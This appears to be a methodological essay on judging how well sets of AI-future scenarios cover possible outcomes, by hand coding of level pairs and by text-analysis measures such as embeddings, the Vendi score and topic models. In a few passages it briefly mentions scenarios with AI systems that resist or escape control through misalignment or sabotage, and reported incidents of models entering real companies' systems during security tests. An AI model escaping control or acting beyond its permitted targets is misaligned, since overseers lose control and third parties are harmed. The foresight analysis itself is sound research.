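Five scenarios cannot cover even 75 level pairs. They can be compared two at a time in ten ways. Because each variable has only three levels, the two scenarios must share a level in at least two of those ten comparisons on any given variable, which makes at least 12 shared levels over the six variables. Since 12 is more than ten, some scenarios must share levels on two variables and so repeat a level pair. The highest possible total is 73, or 54 per cent. Covering all 135 would take 12 carefully chosen scenarios.

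The British set covers 61 level pairs, or 45 per cent. The table lists the other 74. In each entry, the first number is the level of the first variable, so "3–1" in the second row would mean that progress takes off and cooperation is low.

| Variables | Covered, of 9 | Empty level pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, developers | 5 | 1–1, 2–3, 3–2, 3–3 |
| Pace, cooperation | 5 | 1–3, 2–2, 3–2, 3–3 |
| Pace, as intended | 3 | 1–1, 1–3, 2–1, 2–2, 3–2, 3–3 |
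| Pace, gains | 4 | 1–1, 1–3, 2–2, 3–2, 3–3 |
| Pace, open models | 5 | 1–1, 2–3, 3–2, 3–3 |
| Developers, cooperation | 4 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–1, 3–2, 3–3 |
| Developers, as intended | 5 | 1–2, 2–1, 3–1, 3–3 |
| Developers, gains | 3 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–1, 2–2, 3–1, 3–3 |
| Developers, open models | 3 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–1, 2–3, 3–1, 3–2 |
| Cooperation, as intended | 5 | 2–1, 2–3, 3–1, 3–2 |
| Cooperation, gains | 3 | 1–3, 2–1, 2–2, 2–3, 3–1, 3–2 |
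| Cooperation, open models | 4 | 1–2, 2–1, 2–3, 3–1, 3–3 |
| As intended, gains | 4 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–1, 2–3, 3–2 |
| As intended, open models | 5 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–1, 3–3 |
| Gains, open models | 3 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–1, 2–2, 3–1, 3–3 |

Every level of every variable appears at least once, so checking one variable at a time would find no gaps. There are three patterns in the pairs of levels.

The number of developers and the openness of models always rise together in these scenarios. Those with one or two developers have weak open-weight models, those with several have open-weight models that are catching up, and those with many have open-weight models that are nearly level. This is because the office put both factors on one axis, "Distribution and model access", which runs from a monopoly with weak open models to wide competition with strong ones. The set therefore has no scenario in which many companies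 compete at the frontier and all keep their weights secret, or in which a single dominant company publishes its best model.

Progress takes off in only one scenario, which also has low cooperation, systems that resist control, and gains that go to a minority. A policymaker preparing for mass unemployment after a take-off therefore can't use this set to explore what would happen if the systems followed human instructions.

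Similarly, cooperation is high only in Augmented Growth, where systems mostly act as intended and the gains are broad. If a policy succeeds in that scenario and fails in the other four, she can't tell which of the three conditions it needed. The office added the scenario to balance risks with opportunities, and it does, but most of the favorable developments in the set occur together in that one scenario.

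### How much depends on the coder

A different coding can change which level pairs are empty while changing the total of 61 only slightly. If the coder had used the office's security scores to judge whether systems act as intended, Slow Burn would move up to level 3 and Open Frontier down to level 1. The total would fall only to 59, but eight level pairs would become empty and six others would be filled. The security scores are a poor substitute because they also reflect how well criminals and hostile states can misuse AI. An analyst could publish the total with some confidence, but she should publish an individual gap only if it appears under several reasonable codings.

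Guessing at missing information makes a set's coverage look wider than it is. Slow Burn has very little economic gain and doesn't specify who receives it. A coder who assumed that it goes to a minority would raise the total from 61 level pairs to 66.

The choice of variables matters even more. Replacing the spread of gains with the office's scores for adoption, meaning how widely people and firms use AI, brings the total to 64. It also shows that no scenario combines a take-off with low adoption, a gap the original list could not reveal. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is limited or if legal and cultural barriers persist, although its scenarios generally assume the opposite. Sarma and colleagues explain that this future deserves attention because, if progress is rapid inside laboratories but slow to reach the economy,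 outsiders may not see it until developers decide to release their systems.

The office's revision shows the same effect. In the 2023 set, job losses were part of the uncertainty about adoption. In one of those scenarios, summarised in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*, businesses deploy AI widely while automation starts to disrupt the workforce. After peer reviewers commented, the office made job losses a separate uncertainty. Augmented Growth, a scenario new in 2026, scores 4 for adoption and 2 for job losses, a combination that would have been hard to place on the old combined axis.

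### Which gaps matter

An empty level pair may be impossible, unimportant or overlooked, and the count doesn't show which. CFG's account of its method helps here by giving reasons for several exclusions.

Even a combination that looks logically impossible needs checking against the exact definitions. CFG rejected one combination as contradictory: a front-runner at least a year ahead of all competitors, an American lead over China of less than a year, and no international agreement. These conditions contradict one another if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese developer were more than a year ahead, the leading American company would also count as "less than 1 year ahead" because it would be behind. Read literally, the rule excludes every future with a large Chinese lead and no agreement. It fixes three of the nine answers, so it removes 64 of the 512 combinations.

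CFG also ruled out an escalating AI rivalry between the United States and China without automated AI research, arguing that AI would not become a national security priority without very rapid gains. The British team's Open Frontier scenario comes close to this combination. In it, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it, yet the world has split into American and Chinese spheres and state cyberattacks are driving escalation. The two teams define rivalry differently, since CFG requires both governments to launch very large AI projects. Still, a combination should stay on the list if one expert group considers it unrealistic but another has written a scenario about it.

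Whether a gap matters depends on the decision the scenarios are meant to inform. CFG left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible, but thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. That choice is sensible for a security planner, but a minister deciding whether to ban open-weight models would not see the future in which a ban would prevent no disaster and would deprive society of any benefits the models bring.

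Before calling a gap overlooked, the analyst should look for it in other collections. Several of the 74 empty level pairs appear elsewhere:

| Missing from the British set | Where something similar appears |
|---|---|
| Progress slows, cooperation is high | *Plan A* |
| Progress slows, systems often don't act as intended | RAND's "The Corked Bottle" |
| Progress takes off, many developers lead | An ending that CFG added to its "Take-off" scenario |

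In the last of these cases, CFG noticed the gap itself and added the ending after competitive open-weight models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek made a wider spread of developers more credible.

High cooperation with gains that go to a minority is a better candidate for an overlooked future. An agreement that allowed only a few licensed companies to build the most advanced systems could lead to it, by making those systems safer and the companies' owners very rich. This combination matters to governments because they might sign such an agreement for safety reasons and then face the anger over inequality that the British set describes only alongside low cooperation. To confirm that nobody has written this scenario, an analyst would have to code the full texts of the other collections.

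Coding pairs can't reveal every gap. A set could cover all 135 level pairs and still lack an important combination of three levels, and no coding can reveal a variable missing from the list.

### A check against the events of 2026

An analyst can look for missing variables by checking the existing ones against actual events. She needs a list of dated events from someone who has no stake in the scenarios, such as every entry in a public incident register between two dates. She keeps only the events that happened after a scenario set appeared, which for the British set means after 15 June 2026. Two coders then judge whether the variables can describe each event at all and whether any scenario contains something like it.

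In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic and other developers disclosed that their AI models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. The variable "systems act as intended" only roughly describes this, because the models were doing the kind of task their testers had set, but against targets the testers never meant them to attack. Slow Burn has AI agents that surprise their operators by deleting emails, and Open Frontier has systems that escape control through misalignment, sabotage or cascading failures. A lenient coder would count the incidents as a match with either scenario, but a strict one would point out that none of those causes is an accident during a test. If similar events kept appearing on the list, the strict coder could argue for a new variable, such as how safely developers test their models.

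An event can also sound like a match without meeting a scenario's definition. Sarma and colleagues report that on 5 February 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". A coder who relied on headlines would record this as a match for CFG's automated AI research parameter, but that parameter requires AI to speed up the whole process at least threefold, and the announcement doesn't show whether that happened.

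First reports of an event can also mislead. In January 2026, a social network with more than a million AI agents attracted wide attention. Security researchers then found that people were directing much of the activity. The analyst should therefore wait before coding an event.

Checking the variables against a list of events could show that they omit a kind of event that keeps happening. It could not show that the British scenarios are wrong, because they describe 2030, and something that has not happened by 2026 may still happen by then. It also could not show which scenario the world is heading for, because agents that surprise their operators fit more than one. The list would also be biased towards dramatic incidents and away from gradual changes such as a fall in hiring.

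The result of a check on a scenario's pace depends especially on its date, as the disputes over emissions scenarios showed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. About three months after publishing its forecasting model in December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had changed direction. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder", when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for the work, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An analyst who checked the scenario only in January would have called it too fast, but by spring its lead author was moving back towards it.

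## Measuring the variety of written scenarios with text analysis

Coding scenarios by hand is slow. Software can compare thousands of texts in minutes without anyone defining variables first. But it measures differences between texts, which can arise because the texts describe different futures or only because different people wrote them.

### Three scenarios in thirty words

Suppose an analyst has three very short scenario summaries, all invented.

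| Name | Summary |
|---|---|
| Treaty | A few companies build powerful AI. Governments sign a treaty. Unemployment rises. |
| Pact | Two firms own the best AI. Leaders agree a pact. Millions are jobless. |
| Refusal | Many companies build powerful AI. Governments reject a treaty. Unemployment falls. |

Treaty and Pact describe the same future in different words. Refusal copies the wording of Treaty but reverses all three facts.

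The simplest way to turn a text into numbers is to count its words. The analyst lists every word in the three summaries except "a", "the" and "are", which leaves 22, and records how often each summary uses each one. Every summary is now a list of 22 counts. To compare two such lists, $u$ and $v$, she calculates their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

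Here the top of the fraction is the number of shared words, and the bottom corrects for length, so repeating a summary's full text within it doesn't change its similarity scores. Each summary has ten counted words. Treaty and Refusal share seven, so their similarity is 0.7. Pact shares only "AI" with each of the others, so its similarity to each is 0.1.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so the mean pairwise distance is $(0.9+0.9+0.3)/3 = 0.70$. By cosine distance, Treaty is three times as far from its retelling as from its opposite.

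### From word counts to embeddings

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts placed close together. The software splits the text into words and word fragments, and a neural network turns each one into a list of numbers and adjusts it for the surrounding words. The network then combines these lists into one for the whole text. *StyleDistance* (2024) describes the usual training method. The network receives a text, a second text that should lie near it and a third that should lie far away, and developers adjust the network until it places the first text closer to the second than to the third. A network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together should treat "firms" and "companies" as similar, and so place Pact closer to Treaty than the word counts do. *StyleDistance* uses the same method to build embeddings that reflect style rather than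 content.

The individual numbers in an embedding have no labels, and the scale of similarity scores differs between models, so a score of 0.9 can indicate near-duplicates with one model and unrelated texts with another. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (Anglade, Lehalle and Massy, 2026) used ModernBERT, which gives 768 numbers per text, to embed three versions of one narrative about a European heatwave. The similarities among them were 0.95 to 0.99, but the similarities among one of these versions and two unrelated narratives, about the war in Ukraine and slowing world growth, were still 0.91 to 0.93. With another embedding model, *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) reports an average similarity of only 0.66 between test scenarios for AI agents set in the same sector.

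Length causes a further problem. Many embedding models accept only a limited amount of text and ignore the rest, so two scenarios that share an opening and diverge late could receive identical embeddings. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, a software tool for measuring the diversity of texts, avoid the cut-off by splitting long texts into passages and pooling the results. But the shared part still dominates. Suppose four fifths of two scenarios are identical and their endings have nothing in common. If each text's embedding is the weighted average of its two parts, and the shared part is unrelated to either ending, the similarity is

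$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2} = 0.94.$$

An analyst who cares about endings should embed them separately.

### The effective number of texts

A mean distance of 0.70 is hard to interpret. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that estimates how many distinct items a set contains. The analyst puts the similarities of $n$ texts in a table $K$, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself, and calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of $K/n$. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and show how the set divides among independent directions. The score is

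$$\text{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr),$$

where an eigenvalue of 0 adds nothing. If two of three texts are the same and the third is wholly different, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3}\Bigr) = 1.89.$$

The result is slightly below 2 because one of the two distinct texts takes up two thirds of the set.

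| Three texts | Eigenvalues | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two the same, one wholly different | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| All wholly different | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Treaty, Pact and Refusal, by word counts | 0.58, 0.32, 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.49 |

The Vendi score has an advantage over mean distance in large collections, where mean distance hardly responds to further variety. As the number of equally common kinds of text goes from two to four to eight, the mean distance goes from about 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score goes from 2 to 4 to 8.

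But the score is reliable only if the similarities are. With the values that Anglade and colleagues published, three tellings of one narrative score 1.1 and three unrelated narratives score 1.3, when the ideal scores would be 1 and 3. Their remedy is to remove what the narratives have in common by making the lists of numbers perpendicular to one another. This suits their purpose of tracking how often known narratives appear in the news, but it would be useless for measuring variety because perpendicular lists always get the maximum score.

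An analyst who has coded her scenarios can calculate the Vendi score without embeddings, using the share of variables on which two scenarios have the same level as their similarity. For the five British AI scenarios, the score is about 4.1 out of 5, excluding the spread of gains, which one scenario doesn't state. Anyone who disputes the score can check the individual codes behind it.

Researchers don't always name the other measures consistently. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) found that researchers had used one name for both the sum and the mean of the distances. They tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items, varying the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, and how different the categories were. Several measures beat mean pairwise distance on all three tests. Graph Entropy, which measures how evenly each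 text's distances to the others are distributed, did best overall. These results are useful for someone with a large archive, but they don't show how well any of the measures would work on a set of five scenarios.

### Topic models

A topic model sorts words instead of measuring distances. The analyst gives it a collection of texts and a number of topics. The most common version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats every text as a mixture of topics and every topic as a list of words with probabilities. With $\theta_{dk}$ for the share of topic $k$ in text $d$, and $\phi_{kw}$ for the probability of word $w$ in that topic,

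$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_{k} \theta_{dk}\,\phi_{kw}.$$

One way to estimate these numbers takes three steps:

1. The software assigns every word in every text to a random topic.
2. It goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each, favouring topics that are already common in that text and topics that already contain that word.
3. It repeats the second step until the shares settle down.

LDA gives the analyst a list of typical words for each topic and the share of each topic in each text. The analyst has to name the topics. Thirty words are far too few for a reliable model, but with two topics, the best fit for the three summaries would put "companies", "governments", "treaty" and "unemployment" in one topic and "firms", "leaders", "pact" and "jobless" in the other. Treaty and Refusal would then belong to the same topic. LDA ignores word order, so it can't identify who rejects what, and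 a topic shows which subjects a text covers but not what happens in it.

Rosa, Gudowsky and Repo (2021), in *Sensemaking and lens-shaping*, applied LDA to 16 foresight reports to see how citizens' ideas about the future differ from experts'. One of the reports came from a European project that collected citizens' visions. The researchers tried 12, 15, 20, 30 and 50 topics, got consistent results, and chose 20 because the topics were varied but still distinct.

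| Topic | Share of citizens' report | Average share of other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Food and energy systems transformation | 47.7% | 8.3% |
| Public services using data | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Global economic change | 2.6% | 12.6% |
| National economic growth | 0.2% | 2.2% |

This matches earlier findings that experts stress economic and technological opportunities while citizens stress social concerns. But there was only one citizens' report, so the contrast could partly reflect how that project's staff wrote.

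Rosa and colleagues also list three topics that are absent from the citizens' report, including energy production and distribution technologies. Energy is still a large part of the topic that fills almost half of that report. The absent topic consists of words such as "shale", "gas" and "grid", and the citizens discussed energy in other terms, so a scenario team could mistake its absence for a gap in coverage. Several other topics come almost entirely from one report each. "Competitive leadership through innovation", for instance, is the language of a single Finnish study.

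Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, used LDA to build AI scenarios. They searched the research database Scopus for work that mentioned AI, a term such as "ethics", "regulation" or "economy", and a term such as "predictions" or "trends". They don't report how many records they found. The model returned six topics, which they treat as areas where AI could have a large impact:

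- AI and digital education;
- molecular medicine and cancer;
- machine learning and prediction;
- renewable energy;
- financial markets;
- healthcare.

They rated each topic for impact and uncertainty and kept education, energy and finance. They then wrote four scenarios: an optimistic future, technological stagnation, a focus on sustainability and an economic downturn.

The six topics describe what the search found rather than how AI might change society. The medical topic's leading words are "gene", "protein" and "expression", and the search term "regulation" probably helped to produce it by matching papers on gene regulation. None of the six topics is about jobs, war or control of AI, although Costa and Aparicio's own literature review discusses a forecast of 40 to 50 per cent unemployment from AI by 2040. An analyst who took her variables from this model would have left out employment.

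Larger collections have similar problems. *Mapping Technological Futures* (2025) groups social media posts about the future into topics, with an average of 14,580 posts per topic. Its largest technology topic has 27,231 posts and is labelled "Disrupty, Vimeo, and Episode Video". This topic seems to reflect how people promote videos more than any expectation about technology.

Text analysis works better as preparation for human judgement. *Generating Futures from Text. Scenario Development using Text Mining* describes using it to summarise publications and find driving factors before anyone writes a scenario. Fergnani and Jackson (2019), in *Extracting scenario archetypes*, start from four generic futures (continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation) and use text analysis to draw material for each from documents about the future. These categories come from futures research, so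 the software doesn't have to discover how futures differ.

### Crossing content with style

Treaty and Pact raised the worry that style could outweigh content even in a good embedding model. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that separates style from content. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* retells one bus journey in many styles, while Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* reports many events in one style. The researchers took 73 texts from each book and had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's styles.

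| | One style | Many styles |
|---|---|---|
| One story | Queneau, rewritten | Queneau, original |
| Many stories | Fénéon, original | Fénéon, rewritten |

The study used 584 texts in French and English and measured how widely each group spread around its centre in 12 embedding models. Varying the story usually increased the spread more than varying the style. Fénéon's originals, which vary the story, were more spread out than Queneau's, which vary the style, in nine models for French and 11 for English. When the stories varied, adding many styles increased the spread further in every model. When the story stayed the same, the results were inconsistent, and in English six models placed the 73 styles significantly closer together than the versions in a single style. Length may have contributed, because the English prompt for the single-style versions also limited them to under 30 words.

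The result is only mildly reassuring for scenario analysts. Fénéon's subjects range from crime to politics to nature, while two AI scenarios share a subject and may differ only in whether a treaty holds. Icard and colleagues also compressed the embeddings to two dimensions before measuring their spread, which can distort distances.

A direct test for scenarios would use futures on one subject. An analyst could write four futures that differ on a few coded variables and tell each in four styles, such as a government report, a news story, a diary and a briefing note. All 16 texts should have about the same length, and readers who don't know the purpose should check that each retelling keeps the facts. For every text, she would then compare two distances:

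- to the same future in another style;
- to another future in the same style.

Each text has three partners of each kind, which makes nine comparisons per text and 144 in all. The retelling is always closer if the embedding responds only to content, and never closer if it responds only to style. She should repeat the test with several embedding models and report results separately for futures that differ in only one fact. Word counts fail on Treaty, which they place closer to Refusal than to Pact.

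Whole-text embeddings would probably match human judgments of similarity moderately well. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of answers written by language models. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for similarity of meaning. Matching the texts sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation to 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but readers rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5. Splitting scenarios into sentences or short passages therefore seems worth the extra computing.

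Another improvement is to remove style before comparing stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, had a language model extract each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and embedded only those. In choosing which of two stories was closer to a third, this method agreed with human judges 82 per cent of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 86 per cent of the time. But the method works best where the differences between stories are large. When the judges compared stories by two different models with a human story, agreement fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance.

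### When language models write the scenarios

Abdelwahed and colleagues note that researchers now use language models to draft foresight scenarios. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that using several models would add less variety than an analyst might hope. It examines the answers of more than 70 models to open-ended prompts and finds that different models often give very similar answers, sometimes with long passages in common.

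Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how much that proves. *Artificial Hivemind* treats a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compares answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. Answering the same question makes texts more alike, even when they propose different ideas. The original pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

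Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted answers by idea, without embeddings. When 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. They calculated the effective number of ideas with the same formula as the Vendi score, using each idea's share in place of the eigenvalues. The result was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 once they removed answers that offered several metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 subjects.

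*Artificial Hivemind* has no comparison with human writers, but Thennal D K and Hatzel do. They gave ten models 44 prompts from an online writing forum and compared the results with stories that forum members had written. When a model's story was the reference, their automated method judged the human story closer in only 9 to 17 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Human stories also differed more from one another. On the other hand, when Su and colleagues used emb-diversity to compare about 800 human essays with about 800 by language models on the same topics, the two groups were almost equally varied in meaning:

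| Embedding | Vendi score, human essays | Vendi score, model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Style | 3.3 | 1.6 |

(The two rows come from different embedding models, so values are comparable only within a row.) Stories leave more room for invention than essays on a set topic, which may explain part of the difference. Scenarios probably fall between the two. The gap is tiny in peer reviews of research papers, which have a fixed form. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.486 for reviews written entirely by AI and 0.467 for the rest.

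Whether models are becoming more alike depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) finds that the cosine distance between models from different families fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over three years on a task of finding unusual uses for objects. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar decline across 32 models. Qiu and colleagues found that the distance between models fell by 10 per cent from 2024 to 2026 when measured with whole-text embeddings, but rose by 9.6 per cent when measured by matching sentences. Models seem to be converging on general themes while their specific content diverges. The specific content matters more for scenarios, because it includes details such as who signs a treaty and who loses a job. Qiu and colleagues also found that individual models increasingly repeat themselves, which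 is a good reason not to take a whole set from one model.

Evidence on how to make model-written text more varied is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their word choice more random, did little to make stories more varied. An analyst can instead set the variation herself by giving each draft a different combination of coded levels, such as high cooperation with gains that go to a minority. The model then only has to write a story that fits the combination, and she can check whether it does.

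### Empty areas and near-duplicates

An empty area in an embedding space doesn't necessarily represent a missing future, because it has no description and may not match any possible scenario. For example, the point halfway between the word counts of Treaty and Refusal contains half of "few", half of "many", half of "sign" and half of "reject", and no scenario corresponds to it. The same can happen in a neural embedding, where the analyst also can't interpret the individual numbers. With 768 dimensions and 200 scenarios, nearly all of the space is empty. Adding a poem or a scenario in Finnish would fill some of it without adding a new future.

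Two-dimensional maps of texts can be misleading. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, such maps captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation between answers. As with the Finnish emergency planners' map, texts that look close together may not be similar, so the map can also hide gaps.

A coded gap is different, because its levels describe it. Polyscene's gaps can also be described, because its scenarios differ by how they end on named drivers, and anyone can state which ending is missing. Once an analyst has described a candidate gap, she can use an embedding to check it. She writes a short summary of the missing future, finds the published passages closest to it, and reads them to see whether any already cover it.

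Embeddings are also good at finding near-duplicates. A collection of 200 scenarios has 19,900 pairs, too many to compare by hand, but one person can read the 100 closest. This requires only a ranking of pairs within one embedding model, not a universal threshold. Pairs like Treaty and Refusal will be false alarms, which a reader can dismiss in seconds. Missed duplicates are more serious because nobody sees them. To estimate how many are missed, the analyst can retell ten of the scenarios in other styles, add the retellings to the collection, and count how many appear with their originals among the closest pairs.

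A researcher can choose texts for human coding by starting with one scenario and repeatedly adding the one whose embedding is furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. This avoids coding ten versions of the same story, but it also favours texts that are merely odd in format or language. She should therefore add some scenarios at random and compare how varied the human codes are in the two groups. If the random texts are just as varied, the embedding distances mostly reflected differences in style.
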